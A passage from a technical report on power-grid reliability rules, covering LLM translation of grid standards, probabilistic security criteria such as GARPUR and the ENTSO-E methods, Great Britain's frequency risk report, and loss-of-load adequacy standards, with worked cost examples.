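The ranking is uncertain. The staged method got four rules right that direct translation got wrong, and direct translation got one right that the staged method got wrong, a split that could easily arise by chance. All three methods failed on the same three rules. Newer models may do better, but even a 25 per cent error rate is high for a whole standard. If each rule had an independent 75 per cent chance of being right, all ten rules in a ten-rule standard would be right about one time in 18.

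Some of the errors would be serious in a grid standard. In one rule, direct translation replaced an "or" with an "and". The EU's definition of the alert state already depends on how a reader groups its "and"s and "or"s. Prolog has no built-in way to express time, so the model tended to turn instructions such as "Stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions. Grid rules contain many deadlines, including the 30-minute limit on exceeding an IROL.

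The model also left vague terms undefined, typically turning a safe distance into a condition named "safe_distance" with no number attached. Zin and colleagues consider this faithful to the law but hard to execute, and conclude that the thresholds must come from outside the model. A translation can therefore count as correct without giving the verifier anything to measure.

Changes that look like helpful clarification are harder to spot. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) used a custom version of ChatGPT-5 to translate Article 6 of the EU's data protection law, which lists the lawful grounds for processing personal data. The paper gives no error rate, but the legal experts who reviewed the output found several changes of meaning. The model narrowed "vital interest" to matters of life and physical integrity, although the experts thought the term could also cover property.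 It added a condition about legal mandates that was missing from the source text. It also turned a factor that courts should weigh by degree into an absolute rule. Repeated runs on the same article sometimes identified different related provisions.

Neither study tested a grid standard or lists such a test in its review of earlier work, though utilities or standards bodies may have run tests that the reviews missed. NERC's planning table would be a good place to start, because engineers could run each translated rule on a small network and compare the result with their own answer. Translating each rule several times would also help. If one version allowed 960 MW after a stuck breaker and another allowed 1,200 MW, the engineers would know which word's meaning to settle before relying on either version.

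## Weighing probability against consequence: the European research proposals

A probability threshold could settle which failures count as "reasonably possible", but the rule would still treat every failure on the resulting list equally. Under N-1, an operator must guard in the same way against losing a line that trips every year and losing a transformer that fails once a century, whether the failure would black out a village or a capital. Several European research projects have proposed weighing each failure by its probability and its consequences.

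Perkin (2018), in *Real-Time Weather-Dependent Probabilistic Reliability Assessment of the Icelandic Power System*, defines risk as probability multiplied by consequence. He names three things N-1 does not account for: how the probability of outside threats changes, how the cost of an outage varies by place and hour, and the trade-off between preventive and corrective action.

### Expected cost on the three lines

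Suppose the three short lines carry 1,000 MW. If one trips, the other two would carry 500 MW each, above their 15-minute rating of 480 MW. Automatic equipment in the city therefore disconnects 200 MW of customers immediately, and operators reconnect them an hour later. Strict N-1 does not allow this load shedding, so it limits the flow to 800 MW. The city's own power stations would then have to supply the other 200 MW, at an extra cost of £30 per megawatt-hour (MWh), or £6,000 an hour.

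To compare the two schedules, an engineer needs the value of lost load, the estimated cost to customers of each megawatt-hour not supplied. Take £10,000, and suppose each line fails once a year. The expected loss from running at 1,000 MW is

3 / 8,760 × 200 MWh × £10,000 = £685 an hour.

| Situation at 1,000 MW | Chance that a line fails within the hour | Cost if it does | Expected loss per hour |
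|---|---|---|---|
| Fair weather; 200 MW lost for an hour | 0.034% | £2 million | £685 |
| Storm with 100 times the failure rate; 200 MW lost for an hour | 3.4% | £2 million | £68,500 |
| Fair weather; all 1,000 MW lost for five hours | 0.034% | £50 million | £17,100 |

The £6,000 precaution is not worth its cost in the first case but is well worth it in the other two. It breaks even when the failure rate reaches about nine times its average.

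In the third case, the disconnection equipment fails with probability q, and the expected loss in fair weather is £685 + q × £16,400. The precaution pays for itself only if the equipment fails about one time in three or more often. At five times the normal line failure rate, a 3 per cent chance of equipment failure is enough to justify the precaution.

N-1 can also be too lax. Suppose the storm is still overhead and the operator has cut the flow to 800 MW, as N-1 requires. If the lines fail independently, the chance of losing exactly two within the hour is about 1 in 2,600. The last line would then trip, and if the city lost 800 MW for five hours, the damage would be £40 million. The expected loss is therefore about £15,500 an hour, more than the £12,000 it would cost to cut the flow to 400 MW, which one line can carry alone. Storms tend to strike neighbouring lines together, so the true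 risk is probably higher.

Daniel Kirschen and Dilan Jayaweera compared deterministic and risk-based security assessments in 2007 and made the general point that schedules satisfying the same deterministic criterion can carry quite different risks.

### The four parts of GARPUR's criterion

The most complete European proposal came from the EU-funded GARPUR project (2013–2017). The proposal built on the treatment of failed corrective action in *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems*. The project called it a "reliability management approach and criterion" because it covers both the test that a schedule must pass and the method for choosing among schedules. *Guidelines for implementing the new reliability assessment and optimization methodology* (Wehenkel, Karangelos and colleagues, 2016) sets out its four parts.

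The objective is to minimise total expected cost. In the notation of the corrective SCOPF, the real-time version is roughly

minimise f(x) + Σ p_c × [g(a_c) + V × E(x, a_c, c)], summed over the contingencies c.

Here f(x) is the cost of the schedule, including any preventive action, and p_c is the probability of contingency c in the next hour, given the weather. The corrective action a_c costs g(a_c), V is the value of lost load, and E is the expected energy not supplied to customers, allowing for the chance that the corrective action fails.

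On its own, this objective would produce schedules that few regulators would accept. In the three-line network, minimising cost would mean raising the flow beyond 1,000 MW to 1,200 MW, the most that the intact lines can carry. That saves £12,000 an hour compared with 800 MW, for an expected loss of £1,370. But about three times a year, the city would lose a third of its imported supply for an hour. Wehenkel and colleagues warn that cost minimisation may accept too high a risk of large interruptions, or concentrate interruptions in small, weakly connected areas. They also distrust the models for rare and severe events, so they want operators to stay mostly within familiar conditions.

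The second part, the reliability target, therefore puts a limit on the probability of a bad outcome:

P(the grid's response is acceptable) ≥ 1 − ε.

In real time, "acceptable" means no system-wide instability and only minor loss of load over the next hour. Each TSO defines "minor" in its own rules. GARPUR's *A New Approach to Reliable and Affordable Electricity Supply in Europe* (2017) gives the example of a 99.9 per cent probability of avoiding severe interruptions.

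If that figure applies to each hour separately, it allows an average of almost nine severe interruptions a year. A controller that only just met the target every hour would have about one chance in 6,400 of completing a year without a severe interruption. In fair weather, the three lines would meet the target at 1,000 MW even if every line failure blacked out the whole city, because the chance of a failure in any hour is 0.034 per cent. In the storm, the target does constrain the schedule. If "minor" means up to 200 MW, the disconnection equipment must fail less than about 1.8 per cent of the time.

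The discarding principle, the third part, determines which contingencies the calculation may leave out. An operator may discard any group of them as long as their combined contribution to expected cost stays below a threshold, even on a pessimistic estimate of the damage. Suppose the threshold is £100 an hour and the worst outcome at 1,000 MW costs £50 million. The following figures assume that the lines fail independently:

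| Lines lost within the hour | Worst-case expected cost, fair weather | Worst-case expected cost, storm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | £17,100 an hour | £1.7 million an hour |
| Any two | £2 an hour | £19,500 an hour |
| All three | Less than a penny an hour | £74 an hour |

In fair weather, the operator need only consider single failures. In the storm, the operator must also consider pairs, but not the loss of all three lines. The rule produces much the same result as an Australian reclassification, but it accounts for damage as well as probability, and nobody has to judge whether an event is "reasonably possible". However, the result depends on the independence assumption, which is least reliable in a storm.

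The relaxation principle applies when no schedule meets the target, or when the software cannot find one in time. The operator then raises the discarding threshold as little as possible, dropping the least risky contingencies first, until a schedule meets the target. GARPUR's specialists in system operation preferred to keep the contingency list unchanged and widen the definition of an acceptable outcome. For the three lines in the storm, raising the threshold would mean having no plan for the loss of two lines, while widening the definition would keep a plan but allow it to disconnect more customers. Wehenkel and colleagues left the choice to pilot tests.

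### N-1 as a special case

Wehenkel and colleagues show that N-1 in real-time operation is a restricted version of the same scheme.

| | N-1 | GARPUR's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Contingencies considered | An essentially fixed list, mostly single failures | A list that changes with the weather and the state of the grid |
| Corrective action | Always works | May fail, with a stated probability |
| Reliability target | Supply continues after every listed single failure | The outcome is acceptable with a chosen probability |
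| Costs counted | Preventive action | Preventive action, plus the expected costs of corrective action and interruptions |
| If no schedule qualifies | Operators decide what to relax | Drop the contingencies with the lowest risk first |

An engineer can recover N-1 from the general formula by fixing the list of contingencies, setting both ε and the probability that corrective action fails to zero, and removing the expected costs from the objective. The formula then requires only that, for every listed contingency, some action brings the grid within its limits. A program built for GARPUR's criterion could therefore also apply N-1, and a TSO could move between the two criteria one setting at a time.

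The last row of the table shows a gap in N-1 as a specification. When no schedule satisfies it, the formula returns "unacceptable" for every schedule, so an automatic controller has no basis for choosing the least bad one. According to Wehenkel and colleagues, individual TSOs may have rules for this situation, but the literature does not document them.

Karangelos and Wehenkel add, in *Probabilistic Reliability Management Approach and Criteria for Power System Short-term Operational Planning*, that the constraint imposed by any reliability rule should ideally cost less than the damage it prevents. On the three lines, N-1 passes this test in the storm but not in fair weather.

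### Finding a schedule and checking it

Like other SCOPF solvers that add contingencies step by step, the real-time algorithm starts with an empty list and finds the cheapest schedule for it. It then simulates the discarded contingencies under that schedule in order of probability, adds the riskiest to the list and repeats until the remaining risk falls below the discarding threshold. It doesn't have to simulate every improbable combination, because it can apply a worst-case cost to those it has not examined. If the optimiser finds no solution, the operator can use the last schedule that worked, and the remaining risk shows how far that schedule falls short of the threshold.

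*Probabilistic reliability management approach and criteria for power system real-time operation* (Karangelos and Wehenkel, 2016) studies this approach on the IEEE RTS-96, a standard test network, using the linear DC approximation. Wehenkel and colleagues consider that approximation unsuitable for most real grids. Their extension to the AC equations sorts contingencies into those that need no corrective action, those that a sufficiently reliable action can handle, and those that no action can handle. Adding up the probabilities in each group shows whether the schedule meets the target.

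Wehenkel and colleagues expect the optimiser to use simpler models than the program that checks its schedules, because the checker can simulate each scenario separately and in parallel. They want the checker to reassess every schedule that the optimiser produces.

GARPUR also drew up versions for longer horizons. The day-ahead version aims for the next day's operators to be able to meet their real-time target across a range of forecasts. The version for maintenance planning covers a year, and the one for new lines covers about 20 years. Each version needs a simplified model, called a proxy, of how operators will behave later. For example, a planner deciding when to take a line out of service has to predict thousands of hourly operating decisions, and GARPUR used machine learning to estimate them without solving each one. The guarantee for a long-term plan then depends on how well the proxy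 predicts those decisions.

### Pilot tests on real grids

Landsnet tested the real-time assessment in its control centre in Iceland. Baldursdóttir reports in *System Operation* that the grid model had 85 buses, 107 branches, 71 generators and 65 loads. The software took a snapshot of the live grid every few minutes and combined it with weather-dependent failure rates and the value of lost load. It ran on what she calls a "reasonable desktop PC", with ten processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory.

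In one example from the pilot, the contingency that would have disconnected the most load was so improbable that its risk was close to zero. The riskiest contingency barely stood out for the load it would have disconnected, but it was far more likely than the others. A yes-or-no check would not have shown either fact. GARPUR reports that the results complemented the N-1 assessment and agreed well with operators' experience. This agreement is reassuring but limited evidence, because operators' experience covers common failures much better than rare ones. The pilot also tested only assessment, so it did not show whether a schedule chosen by the new criterion would have been safe.

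Baldursdóttir also describes an Icelandic load centre with a single connection to the grid. Landsnet installed a microgrid, a small local system, to improve its reliability. The load centre still fails N-1, so the criterion does not reflect the improvement. She asks whether N-1 therefore biases TSOs towards building new infrastructure.

The largest saving came from a planning study by Statnett, the Norwegian TSO, which compared ways of expanding the grid in south-west Norway. Statnett found that the alternative with the higher security of supply cost far more to build than it saved in expected interruptions. Choosing the other alternative saved about 25 per cent, or around €130 million. Statnett used its own software rather than GARPUR's full criterion, so the result supports counting interruption costs in general. It also depends on the value Statnett assigned to interruptions.

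SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that coordinated GARPUR, studied a looser limit on the transfers offered to the electricity market in one Norwegian region. This cut market costs significantly without much change in expected interruption costs. Elia, the Belgian TSO, grouped many possible future operating states into clusters to simulate only a few representative states. The number of clusters affected the risk estimate, so planners had to trade accuracy against computing time.

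The French TSO, RTE, made the most direct comparison with N-1. GARPUR's *Results from pilot testing using the quantification platform prototype* (2017) describes a simulation of a year's operation in south-eastern France, based on data from 2013. For each forecast, the software drew about 100 possible deviations, chose preventive actions under the criterion being tested, and simulated what would happen after each contingency. RTE compared four criteria:

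- no protection against failures (N-0)
- N-1 by preventive action alone
- a probabilistic criterion that considered single failures
- a probabilistic criterion that also considered some double failures.

The probabilistic criterion for single failures achieved similar reliability to preventive N-1 at a lower cost. Including double failures in the criterion could raise the cost with little gain in reliability. When RTE increased the failure rates in the simulation, the probabilistic criterion came close to preventive N-1, as it would for the three lines in a storm.

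RTE attached several warnings to the result. The test omitted the reliability target and the discarding principle, so it covered the cost objective but not the two rules meant to limit it. It used the DC approximation, so it could not detect voltage collapse, which may have made the cheaper schedules look safer than they were. The software also assumed that any failed corrective action would cause a blackout, which RTE called too strong an assumption to be meaningful. That assumption probably made corrective action look riskier than it is, so a better model might have found larger savings.

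Two other EU-funded projects worked on related tools in the same decade. iTesla, led by RTE, developed software for assessing the security of large grids under uncertain forecasts. UMBRELLA, led by the German branch of the TSO TenneT, developed methods for forecasting, assessing risk and choosing remedial actions across several TSOs' grids. Wehenkel and colleagues thought that industrial tools for GARPUR's real-time and short-term assessments could benefit greatly from iTesla's prototypes.

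### Barriers, and the project's answers

A probabilistic criterion needs data that N-1 does not. TSOs have to estimate how often each component fails in different weather, how long repairs take, what interruptions cost, and how often corrective actions fail. The failure rate of corrective actions strongly influenced RTE's results and is hard to measure. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the disconnection equipment in the three-line network fails less than 3 per cent of the time would take about 100 successful operations in a row, or about 33 years at three line trips a year.

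GARPUR proposes that TSOs start by calculating the probability and risk of the contingencies they already check, running the new assessment alongside N-1, and using sensitivity studies to find out which missing data matter most. This is sensible when people read the assessment, but riskier when an optimiser uses it, because the optimiser will tend to favour schedules whose risk the data underestimate.

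Modelling the consequences of a failure is also difficult. RTE's engineers found that choosing a corrective action often means combining several measures, including switching lines, and that existing algorithms handled such combinations poorly. They gave priority to better predictions of what follows a contingency. In the three-line network, losing 1,000 MW for five hours instead of 200 MW for one hour multiplies the expected loss by 25, a larger effect than most plausible errors in a line's failure rate would have.

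The computation needed grows with the time horizon. Landsnet's assessment ran on a desktop computer, but RTE's prototype was slow enough to hinder the whole test. In 2016 Wehenkel and colleagues described optimising a schedule a day ahead as an unsolved problem, because the range of possible wind, demand and weather conditions is continuous and no program can list them all. They proposed planning against a limited set of the most problematic conditions.

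The way countries regulate and pay their TSOs was another obstacle for the project. GARPUR found that incentives and responsibilities were ultimately designed to keep the grid N-1 secure. A TSO that ran the three lines at 1,000 MW in fair weather would save about £5,300 an hour on average, but after a line failure it would have to explain why it had planned to disconnect 200 MW of customers. Baldursdóttir argues that monetary values are easier to explain to non-technical people than engineering limits, and that they allow costs and benefits to be compared directly. That may persuade a regulator, but the customers who lose supply may not be those who gain from the saving. Wehenkel and colleagues say the question of fair distribution is unavoidable but outside the project's scope. They note that a TSO could write fairness into the reliability target or the objective, for example by capping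 the interruptions in any one district.

GARPUR proposed a roadmap to probabilistic reliability management by 2030, with changes to regulation, data, testing and software. It recommended introducing assessment before automatic control, and expected TSOs to take different routes. By 2017, few of its methods had reached industrial software or everyday practice.

The criterion replaces several vague words with parameters, but the project left experts to tune three of them: which outcomes are acceptable, how likely they must be, and how much expected cost the calculation may leave out. The value of lost load also has to be supplied from outside the criterion. Wehenkel and colleagues expect any estimate of it to be "rather noisy", and it varies with the type of customer, the time of day and the length of the interruption. On the three lines in fair weather, the schedule changes once the value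 passes £87,600 per MWh. An engineer who uses £10,000 for the whole city would allow 1,000 MW. A colleague who finds that the 200 MW includes a hospital district, and uses £100,000, would calculate an expected loss of £6,850 an hour and limit the flow to 800 MW.

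## Probabilistic rules in actual operation: continental Europe and Great Britain

GARPUR left experts to choose several of its key numbers. EU law now requires TSOs to write a common method for probabilistic risk assessment, but they have not finished it. In Great Britain, the system operator already estimates how often sudden losses of generation will push the grid's frequency out of range, and the regulator approves the precautions the operator takes.

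### The duty in Article 44

Article 44 of ACER's methodology requires the TSOs to propose the text of the method by 31 December 2027. Regulators must then approve it, so control rooms may start using the method after that date. The method must cover the probability and impact of exceptional contingencies, in which several components fail from a common cause.

ENTSO-E's *Biennial Progress Report on Operational Probabilistic Coordinated Security Assessment and Risk Management* (2023) treats risk as a figure that TSOs can calculate for one contingency or add up over a region. The calculation needs better data on probability and impact than the TSOs had. In 2022, 29 TSOs reported the previous year's grid disturbances, and 22 had done so in the 2023 round by the time the report came out. Too many of the faults had no known cause, and records were sparse between 100 and 150 kV, where many TSOs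 do not own the lines. Of the 21 TSOs that answered a survey, nine recorded the weather at the time of a contingency, and eight calculated the energy not supplied to customers in their security assessments.

For probability, the TSOs planned to test VAFFEL, a method from the Norwegian TSO Statnett:

1. Calculate the average yearly failure rate of overhead lines at each voltage.
2. Adjust it for each line's own record, so that a line with no failures gets a rate below the average but above zero.
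3. Use past weather at each tower to estimate how the chance of failure rises with the severity of the weather.
4. Apply the forecast to each segment, and calculate the chance that at least one segment fails in the coming hour.

If a storm gives each of a line's 50 segments a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the line's chance of failing is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent. That is about 44 times the average hourly chance for a line that fails once a year.

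As ENTSO-E described it in 2023, VAFFEL ignores wind direction and covers only overhead lines. It also gives a probability for each line separately, whereas the legal duty concerns joint failures. For two lines that each have a 0.5 per cent probability of failure, multiplying the figures gives 0.0025 per cent. If the lines share towers and one fault in five hits both, the probability of a joint failure is 0.1 per cent, 40 times higher.

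### Impact, and the price of a cascade

ENTSO-E proposed measuring impact with a simulation that repeats rounds of tripping, as the earlier test for cascading did, but lets automatic protection act first in each round. Regional coordination centres would run it so that neighbouring TSOs did not rely on conflicting simulations. Each TSO would then estimate how long its customers would be without power and what the outage would cost them.

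If the simulation ends in a cascade, the software assigns a "very high" or infinite cost instead of estimating it, which avoids a hard calculation. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* explains that an N-1 simulation can stop as soon as the outcome is unacceptable, while a probabilistic one must continue until the cascade halts. Small differences in the timing of protective relays can change where the cascade halts. An earlier study of the French grid included few multiple failures but still needed almost 20 million simulations, which took 23 hours on 10,000 processor cores.

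An infinite value also makes the probability irrelevant, because any nonzero probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. At 800 MW, the chance that two of the three short lines fail within the hour and black out the city is about 1 in 2,600 in the earlier storm and 1 in 26 million in fair weather, but the risk is infinite in both cases. If the software counts the last trip as a cascade, the flow must stay at 400 MW whenever the assessment includes that pair of failures. In 2023, ENTSO-E listed the point at which a simulation becomes a cascade as an open question.

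The first probability calculations were due in early 2024. In April 2025, ENTSO-E's operations committee was considering "key principles" for the method to share with the European Commission, ACER and national regulators, according to committee minutes (ENTSO-E, 2025). The third progress report followed in December 2025. In announcing it, ENTSO-E cited advances in data collection, impact assessment and the testing of probability calculations, but gave no figure for acceptable risk. In 2023 the working group had hoped that a first implementation would show TSOs the risk they already run and so help them agree on an acceptable level.

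According to *Risk-based probabilistic system security assessment* (2026), Swissgrid, the Swiss TSO, intends to use a probabilistic method from operational planning through to real time. The method would combine uncertain generation and demand, the probability of each contingency, and a simulation of cascading failures.

### A complement to N-1

ENTSO-E presents its probabilistic method as a complement to N-1, and in 2023 it told TSOs not to treat it as a replacement. Operators find N-1 easy to trust because it is easy to understand. But a program that applies both tests needs a rule for combining them.

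If a schedule must pass both the N-1 test and the risk test, the risk test can only make N-1 stricter. It could stop an operator from running the three lines at 800 MW in a storm, but it could never allow 1,000 MW in fair weather. The cheaper schedules in RTE's pilot test would also fail, because any schedule cheaper than the cheapest N-1 schedule must break N-1. If passing either test is enough, 1,000 MW becomes lawful in fair weather, but 800 MW stays lawful in the storm because it passes N-1.

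ENTSO-E's 2023 report supports both readings. It describes the risk figures as extra information for operators, but it also says the method might treat the grid as secure even when a contingency would disconnect customers, if that contingency is improbable enough.

### N-1 as a limit on consequences

France's RTE has funded research that treats N-1 itself as a rule about risk. Jeanson and Tindemans (2025), in *Risk-based approach to the Optimal Transmission Switching problem*, describe a policy that TSOs apply mainly to subtransmission, the lower-voltage part of their grids. Operators set a limit on the acceptable consequences of each contingency, and the more likely the contingency, the stricter the limit. In the fuller N-1 formula, the permitted loss D then depends on the probability p_c:

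loss(x, c) ≤ D(p_c), where D falls as p_c rises.

In the cases studied, an overload after a single failure is never acceptable, because it could destroy equipment or kill someone. Cutting off an area can be acceptable if the operator has no alternative, or only a prohibitively expensive one.

Take the city that uses 500 MW and has two lines of 400 MW each. The operator can pay local power stations to produce 100 MW all the time, so that either line could supply the rest alone. At £30 per MWh, that costs £3,000 an hour. Or the operator can split the city in two, with one line feeding each half. If each line fails once a year and customers lose power for an hour, the expected loss is

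2 / 8,760 × 250 MWh × £10,000 = £571 an hour.

Splitting is cheaper unless outages last more than about five hours. A planner could use the same split to get around NERC's rule on disconnecting customers, but here the operator chooses it openly and has to find the split with the lowest risk. Jeanson and Tindemans define risk as the sum over all contingencies of probability times load lost.

An uneven split can make that sum smaller. If one line fails three times a year and the other once, an equal split loses 3 × 250 + 1 × 250 = 1,000 MW a year. Putting 400 MW on the more reliable line and 100 MW on the other reduces this to 700 MW, but the largest single blackout grows from 250 to 400 MW. The model has no cap to prevent this. It also does not define "prohibitively expensive", so someone must still choose the price at which an operator may stop protecting an area.

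### Great Britain's frequency report

Great Britain has quantified the risk from a narrower problem, the fall in grid frequency when a large power station trips. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) must keep the frequency, nominally 50 hertz (Hz), within bounds. Since the power cut of 9 August 2019, the security standard has required NESO to publish a Frequency Risk and Control Report (FRCR), which sets out which losses NESO will cover, at what cost, and what risk remains. Ofgem, the energy regulator, approved the first edition in May 2021, according to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report (FRCR)* page.

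How fast the frequency falls depends on inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines, which engineers measure in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s). The initial rate is

50 × lost power / (2 × inertia).

On 14 March 2025 three generating units tripped almost together, and the grid lost about 1.8 gigawatts (GW). A loss of that size makes the frequency fall at 0.375 Hz per second with 120 GVA·s of inertia, and at 0.44 Hz per second with 102 GVA·s. If the frequency starts at 49.85 Hz, NESO's cautious assumption, and nothing responds, it passes 49.2 Hz after 1.7 seconds with the higher inertia and 1.5 seconds with the lower. Dynamic Containment, a reserve that batteries currently provide, must start responding within 0.55 seconds and reach full output within one second, so fast batteries can replace some of the inertia.

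NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) explains the method. NESO first fixes a policy, meaning a minimum inertia and an amount of reserve. Its model then calculates the largest loss the grid could absorb in each half-hour without crossing each of four thresholds: 50.5, 49.5, 49.2 and 48.8 Hz. Automatic load shedding starts at 48.8 Hz. NESO compares these limits with a list of possible losses and adds up the ones that exceed them. For a threshold θ, the expected number of crossings a year is roughly

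R(θ) = Σ λ_e × h_e(θ), summed over the events e.

Here λ_e is how often event e occurs in a year, and h_e(θ) is the share of half-hours in which the event would breach θ.

The events fall into three groups:

- **Loss of a single unit**, such as a generator or an undersea link. NESO counts unplanned trips over three years and averages them by fuel type, except for the links, which it treats individually.
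- **A transmission fault** that disconnects units and also trips small generators on local networks. NESO uses historical fault rates per length of circuit or per busbar.
- **Simultaneous loss of several units.** These events are too rare and complicated to model physically, so NESO estimates them statistically.

### What the extra reserve buys

The 2025 edition proposed lowering the minimum inertia from 120 to 102 GVA·s, which would cut annual costs from £266 million to £170 million. The risk of falling below 49.2 Hz would barely change, from once in 7.28 years to once in 7.24, because NESO buys enough fast reserve to compensate. NESO would continue to cover every loss of a single unit, but would take no extra measures to cover all events in the other two groups. Covering them all would double spending on low-frequency Dynamic Containment and require more capacity than the market has.

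NESO also proposed holding 200 MW more of this reserve than the single-unit policy requires.

| Extra reserve, at 102 GVA·s | Below 49.5 Hz | Below 49.2 Hz | Below 48.8 Hz | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 times a year | Once in 7 years | Once in 26 years | £0 |
| 100 MW | 2.56 times a year | Once in 13 years | Once in 29 years | £1.61 million |
| 200 MW | 1.85 times a year | Once in 23 years | Once in 30 years | £3.23 million |
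| 300 MW | 0.5 times a year | Once in 28 years | Once in 31 years | £4.84 million |

NESO already held the first 100 MW under the previous edition, so the improvement over existing practice is from about once in 13 years to once in 23 years.

The choice of 200 MW implies a value for preventing a fall below 49.2 Hz, although the table does not give one. The second 100 MW costs about £48 million for each such fall it prevents, and the third would cost roughly £200 million for each. Stopping at 200 MW makes sense if preventing one is worth between those two amounts. This calculation ignores smaller dips, which the third 100 MW would reduce from 1.85 to 0.5 a year, so a regulator who cared about those might have bought it as well.

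### Where "once in 23 years" comes from

Most of the remaining risk comes from two kinds of simultaneous loss. For a large one, like that of March 2025, NESO assumes 0.73 events a year, whereas earlier editions assumed one in 20 years. With the extra 200 MW, the reserves cover such a loss 98.8 per cent of the time. For the largest plausible loss, often more than 2 GW, NESO assumes once in 30 years and expects the frequency to fall below 48.8 Hz. Together they give

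0.73 × 0.012 + 1/30 = 0.042 a year, or once in 24 years,

which is almost the whole of the published figure.

NESO chose the once-in-30-years assumption deliberately, although its calibration from six years of observations gave once in 272 years. Using the calibrated figure would change "once in 23 years" to roughly once in 70. The caution is justified, because six years without such an event would show only that it happens less often than about once every two years. But the estimated risk of falling below 48.8 Hz, also once in 30 years, then comes almost entirely from NESO's assumption.

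The model also uses a low estimate of the inertia from customers' equipment, the slowest response that battery contracts allow, and simultaneous losses, all of which err on the safe side. However, it treats the whole country as a single rotating mass, so it cannot show regional differences in frequency, and it does not measure the harm done after a threshold is crossed. NESO last fully reviewed its load-shedding scheme in 2001. Since then, many small generators have joined the local networks that the scheme disconnects, so shedding load now also removes generation. A new review is due to start in 2026.

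### What Ofgem approved

The proposal took a year to approve. In May 2025, four of the seven members of the panel that oversees the security standard voted for it and three abstained. Ofgem then held its own consultation, in which only about a third of the 15 respondents were in favour. It also commissioned *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (2026) from Keith Bell of the University of Strathclyde. Bell found that the evidence mostly covered a reasonable set of factors, but that NESO had not presented it clearly enough to give others confidence in the level of risk. He also called for a sector-wide discussion of what risk is acceptable.

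In its first *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025), Ofgem sent the report back on 12 December 2025, mainly because it wanted more detail on the assumptions. NESO's reply included evidence that its simulator closely reproduced the frequency recorded on 14 March 2025, and that a consultancy got the same results after rebuilding the simulator in different software. These checks support the simulator's physics but not the event rates.

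Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) approved all the recommendations on 28 May 2026. NESO plans to lower the minimum inertia to 110 GVA·s for at least ten weeks, then to 102 GVA·s for at least ten more. Each stage should include at least one major frequency event and at least ten hours of operation in the new range. If serious problems appear, NESO will return to the previous level. The trial can show whether the grid behaves as the model predicts, but an event expected once in 23 years has less than a 2 per cent chance of occurring in 20 weeks.

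### The two as specifications

| | European method | Great Britain's FRCR |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Probability times impact of each contingency | Yearly number of crossings of four frequency thresholds |
| Model | Regional networks, with repeated tripping | The whole country as one rotating mass |
| Risk accepted | No level agreed by 2023 | About once in 23 years below 49.2 Hz and once in 30 below 48.8 Hz |
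| Status | Proposal due by the end of 2027 | Approved in May 2026, with the next edition due in 2027 |

The British number is easier to define partly because frequency is nearly the same everywhere on the grid. A European method has to account for flows on thousands of lines and for TSOs that restore supply in different ways. The FRCR does not cover overloaded lines, so it cannot be used to determine how much power the three-line network may carry.

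The number also goes out of date, since it depends on recent failure rates and on the generators expected to run in the coming year. NESO normally revises it every year, but in March 2026 Ofgem's *SQSS FRCR 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) suspended the 2026 edition, which could not have appeared before December, three months ahead of the next one. A verifier that uses the number should therefore store an expiry date with it, and a rule for what applies if the next edition is late.

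Ofgem approved a set of precautions, and NESO estimated the risk remaining under them at once in 23 years. An automatic controller could satisfy the precautions and still raise the risk. Suppose it cut costs by running the largest units together more often, so that the reserves failed to cover a large simultaneous loss in 5 per cent of half-hours instead of 1.2 per cent. The minimum inertia, the extra 200 MW and the cover for every single unit could all remain in place, but the frequency would fall below 49.2 Hz about once in 14 years. The specification would have to limit R(θ) itself to keep the risk at the level Ofgem was shown, and the verifier would have to recalculate R(θ) from the schedules the controller produced.

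## Enough generation: the one-day-in-ten-years standard

NESO's "once in 23 years" is an expected count, a model's average over many possible years. Planners have used the same kind of figure since the 1940s to decide how many power stations a grid needs. The figure measures adequacy, meaning whether there is enough generation to meet demand. The usual North American target allows a shortage on one day in ten years.

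### Counting days, hours and megawatt-hours

Let C be the generating capacity available at some moment and L the demand. Both are uncertain, because power stations break down and the weather changes. Planners summarise the risk that C falls below L in several ways:

- Loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) is the expected number of days a year with a shortage: Σ P(C < L at some time on day d), summed over the days.
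- Loss-of-load hours (LOLH) is the expected number of hours with a shortage: Σ P(C < L in hour h), summed over the hours.
- Expected unserved energy (EUE) is the expected shortfall in megawatt-hours: Σ E[max(0, L − C)], also summed over the hours.

Take a small grid of identical 100 MW units. Each unit is out of service on 5 per cent of days, independently of the others. Demand reaches 800 MW for four hours every day and is far lower the rest of the time. With ten units, the grid is short if three or more are out, and the chance of that is

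1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ − 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ = 1.15 per cent.

Over 365 days that comes to 4.2 days a year. The reserve margin in the table is the installed capacity above peak demand, as a share of peak demand.

| Units | Reserve margin | LOLE, days a year | LOLH, hours a year | EUE, MWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 4.2 | 16.8 | 1,839 |
| 11 | 37.5% | 0.57 | 2.3 | 244 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.067 | 0.27 | 29 |

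Twelve units meet the standard of 0.1 days a year, but with eleven the expected number of shortfall days is nearly six times that limit. The margin is so high because the grid is small. A grid with ten times the demand needs only 93 units of the same kind, a margin of 16 per cent, because independent breakdowns average out over a larger fleet.

The two grids then have similar LOLEs but offer different protection. A shortfall of one unit forces the small grid to disconnect an eighth of its load and the large grid an eightieth.

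### Where the number came from

Engineers were discussing probability methods for this problem in the 1930s. In 1947 G. Calabrese published one of the first papers to calculate the expected number of days on which peak demand would exceed available capacity. *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues, 2021), written for an IEEE working group, recounts this history and notes that Calabrese described his result loosely, in one place as a "loss of load duration" and in another as a number of days. The difference hardly mattered because he had only daily peaks to work from.

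Roy Billinton and Kelvin Chu later investigated the origin of the target. According to Stephen and colleagues' summary of their account, the industry settled on 0.1 days a year during the 1960s. Earlier authors had wanted each operator to choose a criterion by weighing the cost of extra capacity against the cost of shortages, but later ones mostly took the number as given.

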